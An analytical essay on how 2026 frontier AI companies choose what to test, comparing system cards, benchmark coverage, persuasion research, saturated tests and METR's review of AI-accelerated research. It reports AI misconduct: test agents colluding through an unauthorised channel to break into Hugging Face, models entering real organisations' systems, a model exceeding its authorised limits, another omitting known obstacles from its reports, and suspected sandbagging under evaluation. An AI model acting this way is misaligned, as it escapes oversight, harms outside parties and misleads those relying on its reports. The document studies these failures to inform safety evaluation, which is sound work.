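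The clearest sign of reactivity in AI testing would be a company testing more for a danger after giving it a threshold, and less after removing the threshold, while the danger itself stayed the same. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, money and experts would go to biology because it has a threshold, so the best evidence would be about biology, and that evidence would make biology look like the best-founded worry. Commensuration would show up in decisions if executives weighed results that had a tier and passed over results that had none.

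A company might test just as heavily for biological weapons without a threshold, because an engineered pandemic is among the worst harms anyone can imagine a model contributing to. Heavy testing for them is therefore not reactivity in itself.

### Tests with and without a threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, opens with the evaluations that belong to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and then reports a great many others. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 3 September, the section on the Preparedness Framework comes tenth and starts on page 71. The two cards divide roughly as follows:

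| Card | Tied to the company's thresholds | Tested outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Chemical and biological weapons; AI research; misalignment | Cyberattack; covert influence campaigns; malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages; child safety; mental health; political bias; elections |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Jailbreaks; users under 18; health; false statements; obedience to restrictions; deception of users; how well monitors can catch misbehaviour |

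Cyberattack is hard to place in Anthropic's row because the company's legal framework covers it but its voluntary policy does not. The card presents the cyber tests separately. Under Google DeepMind's categories, cyberattack would move to the middle column, and perhaps the influence campaigns would too.

Companies also test for dangers that have no threshold. Pages 20 to 70 of OpenAI's card cover alignment (whether the model does what its developers intend) and monitorability (whether people or software can catch it when it doesn't). Neither is one of OpenAI's three tracked categories, although the High tier in cybersecurity gives OpenAI a reason to care about both.

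The thresholds have more influence over what a result leads to. In one comparison, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic tested. In longer conversations, it did worse than its predecessor on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic published both findings, but its policy sets no level at which either would require action. By contrast, a finding that the model could help someone make a known biological weapon leads to a particular set of filters.

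Even this difference isn't absolute, because a company that is worried enough can act without a threshold. Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks because the model was good at cyberattacks, for which the policy has no threshold.

### What public benchmarks cover

Companies also report results on public benchmarks, standard sets of questions that anyone can put to a model. Most were not designed to test for dangerous capabilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measures how far six such benchmarks cover the abilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice associates with systemic risk. The six include MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and BBQ, a test of social bias.

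The researchers first had experts label a sample of 597 questions by hand, using a list of thirteen capabilities and nine propensities. A propensity is something a model is inclined to do, as opposed to something it can do. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, label all 194,955 questions. Its labels matched the experts' fairly well, at 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A question could count towards more than one category:

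| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | 642 |
| Cyberattack | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

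The large numbers are somewhat suspect. Most of the questions on falsehoods are MMLU exam questions, included on the reasoning that a wrong answer is a false statement. MMLU's scored test has only about 14,000 questions, so most of the 115,700 that Prandi and colleagues counted are presumably practice material. Their totals also differ slightly between tables. The labelling model put 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts, under a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number under falsehoods. It seems more likely to have labelled the questions in bulk than to have judged each one separately.

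The results also depend on how the questions are grouped. Prandi and colleagues report that 88.2% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but they count falsehoods and bias as parts of it. Only 642 questions, 0.3% of the total, test manipulation, persuasion or deception directly.

The counts of zero are more reliable, since none of these problems would make a benchmark about self-replication count as one about an unrelated subject. But the study covers only public benchmarks, not the companies' own threshold tests or the confidential work of evaluators such as METR. Companies' thresholds have led them to test for two of the three capabilities with no public questions, self-replication and AI research. The gap that Prandi and colleagues found in public testing is therefore some of the best evidence that thresholds led to new measurements.

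### Persuasion, dropped by one company and added by another

The closest thing to an experiment on this subject came in 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed their persuasion categories in opposite directions within five months. OpenAI, which had tracked persuasion since December 2023, dropped it in April. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in September.

While OpenAI had a persuasion category, it ran experiments on people. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, it compared the model's effect on political opinions with that of articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI then tested the voice version on more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Audio clips by the model shifted opinions 78% as much as clips by humans, and conversations with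 it 65% as much as conversations with humans. A week later, the effect had almost disappeared.

On this evidence OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories. Of the four dangers it tracked, persuasion had come closest to the limit for release.

These experiments have no obvious successor in OpenAI's more recent documents. The company's Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, the nine sections before the one on the framework have no heading on persuasion.

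This is what reactivity would look like, but the order of events may be misleading. OpenAI chose when to drop the category, and it may have dropped both the category and the tests because it already doubted that such tests were worth running. At Google DeepMind, at least some of the measuring came before the category. When the company introduced its manipulation threshold, it said the threshold built on research it had already done into how AI systems manipulate people.

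Anthropic has never had a threshold for persuasion, yet it tests how well its models can plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better at this than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1, one of the company's most capable models. Of the three companies, one dropped its threshold and seems to have stopped publishing such tests, another began the research before it had a threshold, and Anthropic tests without one. These cases only weakly support the idea that threshold categories determine what companies measure.

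Researchers outside the companies have produced more striking evidence. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 2024 figures, because the tasks and human opponents were different, but they suggest that the danger did not go away after OpenAI stopped tracking it.

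The loss of the category matters most here. Under its first framework, OpenAI would have had to decide whether a model that could beat champion debaters was still only a medium risk, and a higher rating would have delayed the release. Staff can still take the study seriously under the current framework, but it doesn't affect any rating.

### When models pass the tests

Tests can also stop being useful in the areas that thresholds do cover. A test designed to show that a model hasn't crossed a threshold works only while models fail it. Once strong models pass, the test is saturated, meaning it no longer separates a dangerous model from a merely good one. Opus 4 passed Anthropic's mark on one virology task in 2025, and the tests for AI research have since become saturated too.

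In biology, Anthropic now treats its strongest models as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. It is still an open question, and one no quiz can settle, whether they can also replace a rare specialist and so have reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2.

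Anthropic had teams of experts work with the next version, Mythos 5.2. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates its release to 9 November and says that only organisations Anthropic has verified can use it. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from the model's system card. Participants had 16 hours for a task involving either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare-earth elements. Thirteen of the 16 people on the bacteriophage task and 14 of the 16 on the rare-earth task said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report had so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

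If the graders are right, the model let teams do about three weeks' work in two days, but experts still didn't think the teams' plans would work. Both results bear on whether the model can replace a rare specialist, and no formula combines them. Anthropic stressed the model's poor judgement, such as overrating the novelty of a small variation on existing work, and concluded that it fell short of CB-2. thezvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. That is a fair complaint, because none of the many numbers the exercise produces is a pass mark.

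The evidence also now consists of opinions, such as participants' beliefs about what they could have done without the model and graders' estimates of working days. The 2025 trial of written weapons plans at least had a control group that worked without the model. Asking experts is cheaper, and there may be no better method at this level, since few people in the world could serve as a control group for novel weapons. But it makes AI testing more like the reputation surveys that caused trouble for law schools.

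Those surveys drifted because voters relied on earlier rankings. Something similar could happen when a company judges a new model by comparing it with the last one. Part of Anthropic's case for keeping Opus 5.5 below CB-2 was that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which the company had already placed below the threshold. Even if each comparison is accurate, modest differences can add up until a model crosses the threshold, though no single difference looks large enough to matter. The later judgements also all depend on the first uncertain one.

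OpenAI has had a different problem in biology, where its assessors disagree. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reviews the company's system card for two models released in November 2026. OpenAI's own tests for the High tier showed a slight decline since GPT-6 Astra, while its tests for the Critical tier showed a small net gain. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found that some results had improved and others had worsened. Two leading experts thought the new Astra was weak at coming up with threats.

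thezvi suspects that Astra sensed the tests and did worse than it could, deliberately or not. OpenAI did report more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model can tell a test from ordinary use. It would be a peculiar form of reactivity, since the thing that changes under measurement would be the model itself. But different tests of a broad ability often disagree for duller reasons, and the results he cites don't distinguish between the two explanations.

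In cybersecurity the tests still work, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are all already at Critical, OpenAI's highest tier. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model it released to a few vetted customers on 5 November, the same rating as GPT-6 Astra. According to The Insider's Russian-language report, *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, it scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting security flaws. Astra scored 42.4%, and GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI had rated High, scored 32.1%. The benchmark can therefore distinguish two models that share a rating, and it has plenty of room left to distinguish stronger ones.

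Counts of real software flaws have begun to serve as evidence alongside such scores. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity. The model also helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These results show a serious ability directly, without a proxy task. But the counts also depend on how long the researchers searched and how many flaws there were to find, so they are a poor way to compare models.

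### The incidents of 2026

METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. It reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills had taken part, after exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly.

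OpenAI had more trouble with its agents in September and paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months. The Insider reports that training resumed in October with stronger protections and with the models cut off from the internet. Also in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

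OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, treated all three models in the company's newest family as High in cybersecurity. Whether or not the agents ran on one of those models, OpenAI can hardly have overlooked its best systems' skill at hacking.

There is still a case for calling the attack a failure of capability measurement. OpenAI had not rated any of the three Critical. Agents that break into a real company's systems without human guidance are at least partway to that level, and less than a month later OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached it. But one break-in doesn't show that the agents could do the same across many well-protected systems. A higher rating would also have helped only if it had led staff to build a more secure enclosure for the test.

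The failures seem to lie mostly in that enclosure and in what the agents were inclined to do. Capability thresholds deliberately leave out inclination, following Shevlane and colleagues' advice to assume the worst about a capable model. On that assumption, staff would never have tested a strong hacking model anywhere it could reach the outside world. The reasoning behind thresholds therefore covered the incidents, but the companies applied it less thoroughly to their own testing than to customers and released products.

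Under these frameworks, a company usually tests a model to learn which safeguards it needs, so the testing begins before the company knows what they are. Testers often remove safeguards as well. As a result, a model may have the fewest restraints during testing, when its developers know the least about it.

Tighter enclosures can make tests less realistic. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a hacking test with no internet connection may not be realistic, because real attackers are online, but that with a connection a model might look up a known flaw instead of discovering one. They work for Pattern Labs, which designs such tests, and were writing about accuracy well before the incidents. Testers now have to weigh realism against the possibility that the model attacks somebody.

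The EU Code does list colluding with other AI systems, a propensity that fits the Hugging Face attack. Prandi and colleagues found no public benchmark questions about it, and none of the three leading companies' frameworks has a separate threshold for it. By September, though, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra had a section on unintended communication between agents.

Anthropic was formally better prepared, because misalignment is one of its four thresholds. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The threshold gave the company a place to record the incidents' effect on its assessment, where outsiders can see the change, but it did not prevent the incidents.

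GPT-6.1 Astra is the hardest case to fit into OpenAI's categories. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, at the highest dangerous-capability tier in its framework. It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra over a failing for which the framework has no tier. If the Journal's account is right, the year's most drastic release decision was not based on a capability threshold. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that this model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

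OpenAI has also built a new test based on the Hugging Face attack. It gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether the model goes outside its set limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's announcement of Astra. On a test modelled on the same attack, The Insider reports rates of about 5% for GPT-5.6 Cyber and under 1% for GPT-6 Cyber. The gap between 48% and 5% for two models of the same generation suggests that either the test conditions or the models' training differed considerably, so the two sets of figures should not be compared directly.

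A score of 0% is encouraging, but newspapers around the world reported the attack, and later models may well have been trained on those reports. OpenAI worries that a model could recognise such a test and behave differently, so it tries to make the conditions realistic. A low rate is better evidence of how an agent would behave in situations like the July attack than in ones nobody has thought of.

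Outside review has widened in the same direction. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate the alignment of its models and the safeguards and monitoring around them. Much of this concerns how models behave and whether anyone would notice, which capability ratings leave out.

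### The case for a narrow focus

Testers are scarce, and careful tests, such as the laboratory trial with novices, are slow, so a company that gave every conceivable harm the same attention would learn very little about any of them. Gekker and colleagues recommend starting from the decision a test is supposed to inform. Testers then work out who might do harm and how, pick out the abilities that would make a critical difference, and set a threshold last. If the decision concerns attacks on a country's infrastructure by its own software developers, and the country has no nuclear plants, there is no need to test for attacks on nuclear plants.

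A threshold helps because it makes people agree beforehand on what would count as dangerous. Gekker and colleagues think arguments at the design stage do much less damage than arguments over a finished result. They also warn that an overly strict test will lead to needless restrictions, and that people may then not believe the test when a real danger appears.

The record of the past three years suggests that, without thresholds, AI researchers might have left some dangers nearly unmeasured. Before companies had thresholds, there were no trials of whether a model helps novices plan a biological weapon, and only preliminary tests of whether a model could copy itself. Of the almost 195,000 questions in the six benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined, 17 are about weapons of mass destruction.

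Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, argue against such a narrow list. They worry that specialised thresholds for advanced and sometimes futuristic abilities draw effort away from harms AI already causes. Their own list of intolerable risks began with capabilities that could be used maliciously. After consulting people from companies, government, universities and civil society, they added harms such as discrimination and economic disruption.

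Bias, by contrast, is among the most heavily measured properties of AI models, with more than 56,000 public benchmark questions. But no level of measured bias requires a company to act, and that may be the more important gap for someone refused a job by a biased system. Economic disruption builds up over years across many models and employers, so no test of one model before its release could detect it. A company can reasonably leave it out of its thresholds as long as somebody else is monitoring it.

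The harder omissions are dangers that belong to a single model but are awkward to test. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds to be "reasonably convenient to measure", which is sensible advice for someone building a test but, across a whole industry, favours abilities that produce a clear score. It is much easier to score whether a model can exploit a known flaw than whether an agent will keep to its task when the task turns out to be impossible. OpenAI had a test of the latter ready within two months of the attack on Hugging Face, although no threshold required one.

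## The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Testing whether AI is speeding up AI research is harder than testing whether an agent keeps to its task, because the answer depends on the work of a whole company. New staff, more computing power and better ideas also speed up research, and a growing company adds all three at once. Anthropic has more than once changed both the wording of its threshold for this danger and the way it measures the danger.

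The extreme form of the danger is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. METR also warns of a milder form, in which extreme and risky capabilities emerge suddenly because AI substantially speeds up AI development. The warning appears in a METR summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposts in German. Companies could then have less time to build protections, even if people still directed the research.

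### From one junior researcher to the whole company

Under the threshold Anthropic had in March 2025, the company would add security protections if a model could fully automate the role of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or if it made AI development scale up too quickly, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. The first condition is well suited to testing because junior researchers write code, run experiments and fix what breaks, and testers can turn each of these into a scored task.

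The current policy still has two parts, but the one about automation is now much harder to meet. As Zinner describes it, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model that could do a new graduate's whole job would have crossed the 2025 threshold, but it might still be far from the current one if, for instance, it was poor at deciding which experiments are worth running.

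Anthropic can also meet the threshold without any such model, if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. Under the policy, the company compares its pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further.

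Anthropic notes in the policy that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. In July, METR (2026) published a staff member's model that helps explain the difference. If AI multiplies a researcher's output of code by eight, and coding takes up half of their time, then in a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas their overall output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as interpreting results.

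If the researcher needs code and other work in fixed proportions, the gain is smaller. A job that used to take an hour, half of it coding, now takes 30 minutes of other work and just under four minutes of coding, so the researcher does about 1.8 times as much work. METR's staff member does not know which assumption is closer to the truth and tries a range of them. A company's progress may rise by less than either figure, because experiments need computing power and discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out.

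### A survey of sixteen people

By early 2026 Anthropic's models had saturated most of its autonomy tests and some of its virology tests. *wunan's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a critic who complained that all the AI research tests in one Anthropic system card were close to saturation. In the same card, heavy users' median estimate was that the model made them twice as productive. The critic suspected that these estimates were inflated, but thought the card offered very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration.

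In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic then argued, mainly from a survey of 16 of its employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. This was a sensible shortcut, since a model that cannot do an entry-level job can hardly automate a whole company's research. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

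METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) raises several objections to the survey. The most important is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%, so even if every employee had ticked it, the result would be compatible with a chance of nearly 50%.

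Five of the sixteen had initially chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey, but the summaries it read gave it no reason to think the pressure had been strong. Anthropic followed up selectively with employees whose answers implied more risk, so the exercise was much more likely to lower the apparent risk than to raise it.

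One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one had not answered directly. METR listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review. It also wrote an updated review without this criticism, because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. One answer in sixteen matters little statistically, but Anthropic had reported the result as unanimous, and that depended on this answer.

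The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Employees were told at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR had already seen people misjudge AI's effect on their own work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a trial METR ran in 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The trial shows that self-reports can be badly wrong, but because it used models from early 2025, it doesn't show that later models slow people down.

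Such trials have since become harder to run. In February, METR (2026) described problems with a later study. One developer admitted to holding back tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, for fear of having to do them without AI. If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, a trial will probably understate the benefit. Trials are therefore becoming more likely to understate the effect of AI, which surveys may overstate.

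METR also objected that the survey addressed only automation, not acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even if people still chose the direction of the research. Anthropic had also not argued explicitly for using AI research as an early proxy for automation in other fields, although METR thought that doing so was probably right.

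METR nonetheless agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. If it had relied only on the original risk report, it would probably have disagreed. So the conclusion was probably right, but some of the best evidence for it appeared only after Anthropic had released the model.

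Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto. According to METR's list, it had earlier reviewed two Anthropic reports on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, in October 2025 and March 2026. It later reviewed the misalignment section of the August 2026 risk report in October and the automated research section in November.

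### From a score to a slope

In August 2026, Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8% on a benchmark called CoBench, below the mark of 85%. This suggests that the model was some way from the ability that an 85% score represents. The result does not show how fast the company's models are improving, which is the other question in the policy.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names Model 2 as one of three unreleased models behind the acceleration that METR reported in November. A model can therefore fall more than 20 points short on one measure while helping to push another measure towards the threshold.

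Anthropic and METR measure pace by the slope of a capability index, meaning the number of points it rises in a year. Anthropic's index, the AECI, is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and combines results from many benchmarks into one number. This is another example of commensuration, and the slope misses whatever the index leaves out. METR notes that the AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. That could exaggerate progress on the vaguer work that makes up much of research, though METR also found signs that the index had sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects.

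Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" in its public risk report that August. METR, which also read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures there. Both can be correct, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the acceleration was to 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

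METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, together with the longer assessment it had carried out inside Anthropic. According to passages thezvi quotes, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and of improvements in training methods, staff surveys, figures for spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model for the assessment. METR also held about 15 interviews with key employees. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

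The full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and they did depend on it. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

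METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR thought the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

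Employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because individual gains do not translate directly into company-wide progress. If everyone at a company were 12 times as productive, the company might still progress only twice as fast because they were all waiting for the same computers. The polls therefore don't contradict METR's estimate or do much to support it.

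### Why estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9

The figure of 1.9 is one slope divided by another. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas explains the method with an invented index that used to rise 15 points a year and now rises 30, so its pace has doubled. With real data, someone has to choose the baseline years, the models to include and the shape of trend to look for.

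The size of a measured speedup depends on the baseline. Suppose an index rises 10 points in one year, 20 in the next and 30 in the third. The third year is twice as fast as the average of the first two (15 points), but only 1.5 times as fast as the second. METR warned that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, using that period as the baseline overstates how much the company has sped up.

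The causes of earlier progress also matter, because Anthropic's policy includes a comparison with the fastest extended progress made without significant help from AI. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speedup in 2025, though it believed AI had since been key to sustaining the faster pace. If that is right, the baseline should include some of the fast progress in 2025, and the company would have to move even faster to double it. If AI caused the 2025 speedup, the baseline should be the slower years before.

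The result also depends on which models are included. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a recently released model, had given 1.7, and METR's estimate was higher because it included newer internal models. In the invented index with a baseline of 15 points a year, a model 25.5 points above last year's best would give 1.7, and an unreleased model three points better would give 1.9.

Including unreleased models could make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose that the index has always risen by 15 points a year and that each model stays inside the company for four months before its release. Someone who compares a newly released model with an unreleased one finished a year later would count 16 months of progress as 12, and find a rise of 20 points instead of 15. A fair comparison treats models the same way in both periods. METR's data did include one unreleased model from 2022,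 but the redactions make it hard for outsiders to tell how far this solved the problem.

Across all developers, the estimate is only 1.4. This may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, which can speed up one company without speeding up the whole field much. The data may also be missing other companies' unreleased models, in which case 1.4 is too low. Anthropic's policy concerns the company's own rate of progress, so the lower figure doesn't contradict the higher one, but it may be more relevant to someone worried about how fast the whole field is moving.

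Only a lasting acceleration would fit the policy's condition that the trend should lead to still faster progress. thezvi mentions an argument that progress in released models jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Suppose the invented index gained 25 points in a year, 10 from a single breakthrough and 15 from ordinary progress. A straight line through the year gives an acceleration of about 1.7 times, while an analysis that allows for a one-time jump shows no lasting acceleration. thezvi thinks the newer internal models rule out the single jump. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis.

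| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| Private August risk report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| METR in November, with newer internal models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| All developers | 1.4 |
| METR's range across different analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |

Even an exact figure for the pace would not show how much of the increase came from AI. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI contributes 0.72, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.18 times its old pace. Its actual pace is about 1.6 times that. By this rough calculation, Anthropic has nearly doubled its historical pace but is well short of doubling the pace it would have had without AI. Its policy mentions both comparisons.

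The threshold of 2 falls inside METR's confidence interval and its range across analyses, so the measurements alone cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote as a reader of her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. A precise threshold makes the disagreement clearer than a word like "dramatic" would, because people have to say which baseline and models they mean. But it can also suggest that someone can measure the pace of research to within a few per cent.

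### What Anthropic told investors

Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports that Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its planned share sale that AI-assisted research could make capabilities advance faster than its safety measures. The warning appeared in the first public version, from 26 October 2026. According to Zinner, who compared the successive versions, Anthropic also warned there that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

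On 2 November Anthropic added that it had missed such an acceleration in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, it declared the threshold met because of its expectations about future models and its overall pace of progress, not because of anything it had observed in current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

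The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, appears to conflict with the prospectus. Anthropic said in the card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's expected pace. But Anthropic has usually announced such findings in system cards, so a reader who consulted only the newest one would have concluded that the threshold was still some way off.

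Anthropic had a good reason to rely on expectations. A company that waited for its results to show that the pace of research had doubled would act long after the doubling began. If the pace doubled overnight, then six months later the average pace over the previous 12 months would be only 1.5 times the old one, because half of that period came before the change. The average would take a full year to reach twice the old pace, and the wait would be longer if new models took months to train.

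The drawback is that few people outside Anthropic can judge whether its expectation of the doubling is reasonable, because they cannot check an expectation against test results. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions also kept METR from describing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models.

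It is also unclear how much METR's work influenced the determination. It came five days after METR published its assessment, but Anthropic had already said in the 2 November filing that such a determination was possible. The two organisations had been discussing the same data for months, so they may have reached similar views together.

The prospectus may have made the news public sooner than the safety policy would have. Companies that sell shares to the public can be liable for leaving out important risks, and a doubling in the pace of research is important to an AI company's investors. The determination takes up a few sentences of the prospectus, and by 12 November Zinner had found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report. A week earlier, in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish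 had promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of progress at Anthropic and where the company stood against its policy. Anthropic has not yet published that report.

Those investors may not regard it as bad news. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic is working hard to build the ability described in its research threshold, whereas it presumably doesn't want its models to have the abilities described in its biological thresholds. Meeting the research threshold is therefore both a safety warning and a sign of commercial success, which makes Anthropic less likely to respond by slowing its research unilaterally. thezvi also gathers from the filing that the company will invite outside evaluators to work within the company but will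 not slow down unless the whole industry does.

The policy sets out work for the company at this threshold. Anthropic plans to log far more of its AI development and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment, partly by examining their internal workings. It aims for its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants combined in its established bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Future risk reports are supposed to describe progress on these plans.

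The determination also exposes a possible gap in the policy, which guarantees a complete outside review of heavily redacted risk reports on models past this threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met without naming any model that has passed it. It could read the guarantee as already in force or as taking effect only when there is such a model. The second reading would delay outside review until after the period when early warning is most useful.

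### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

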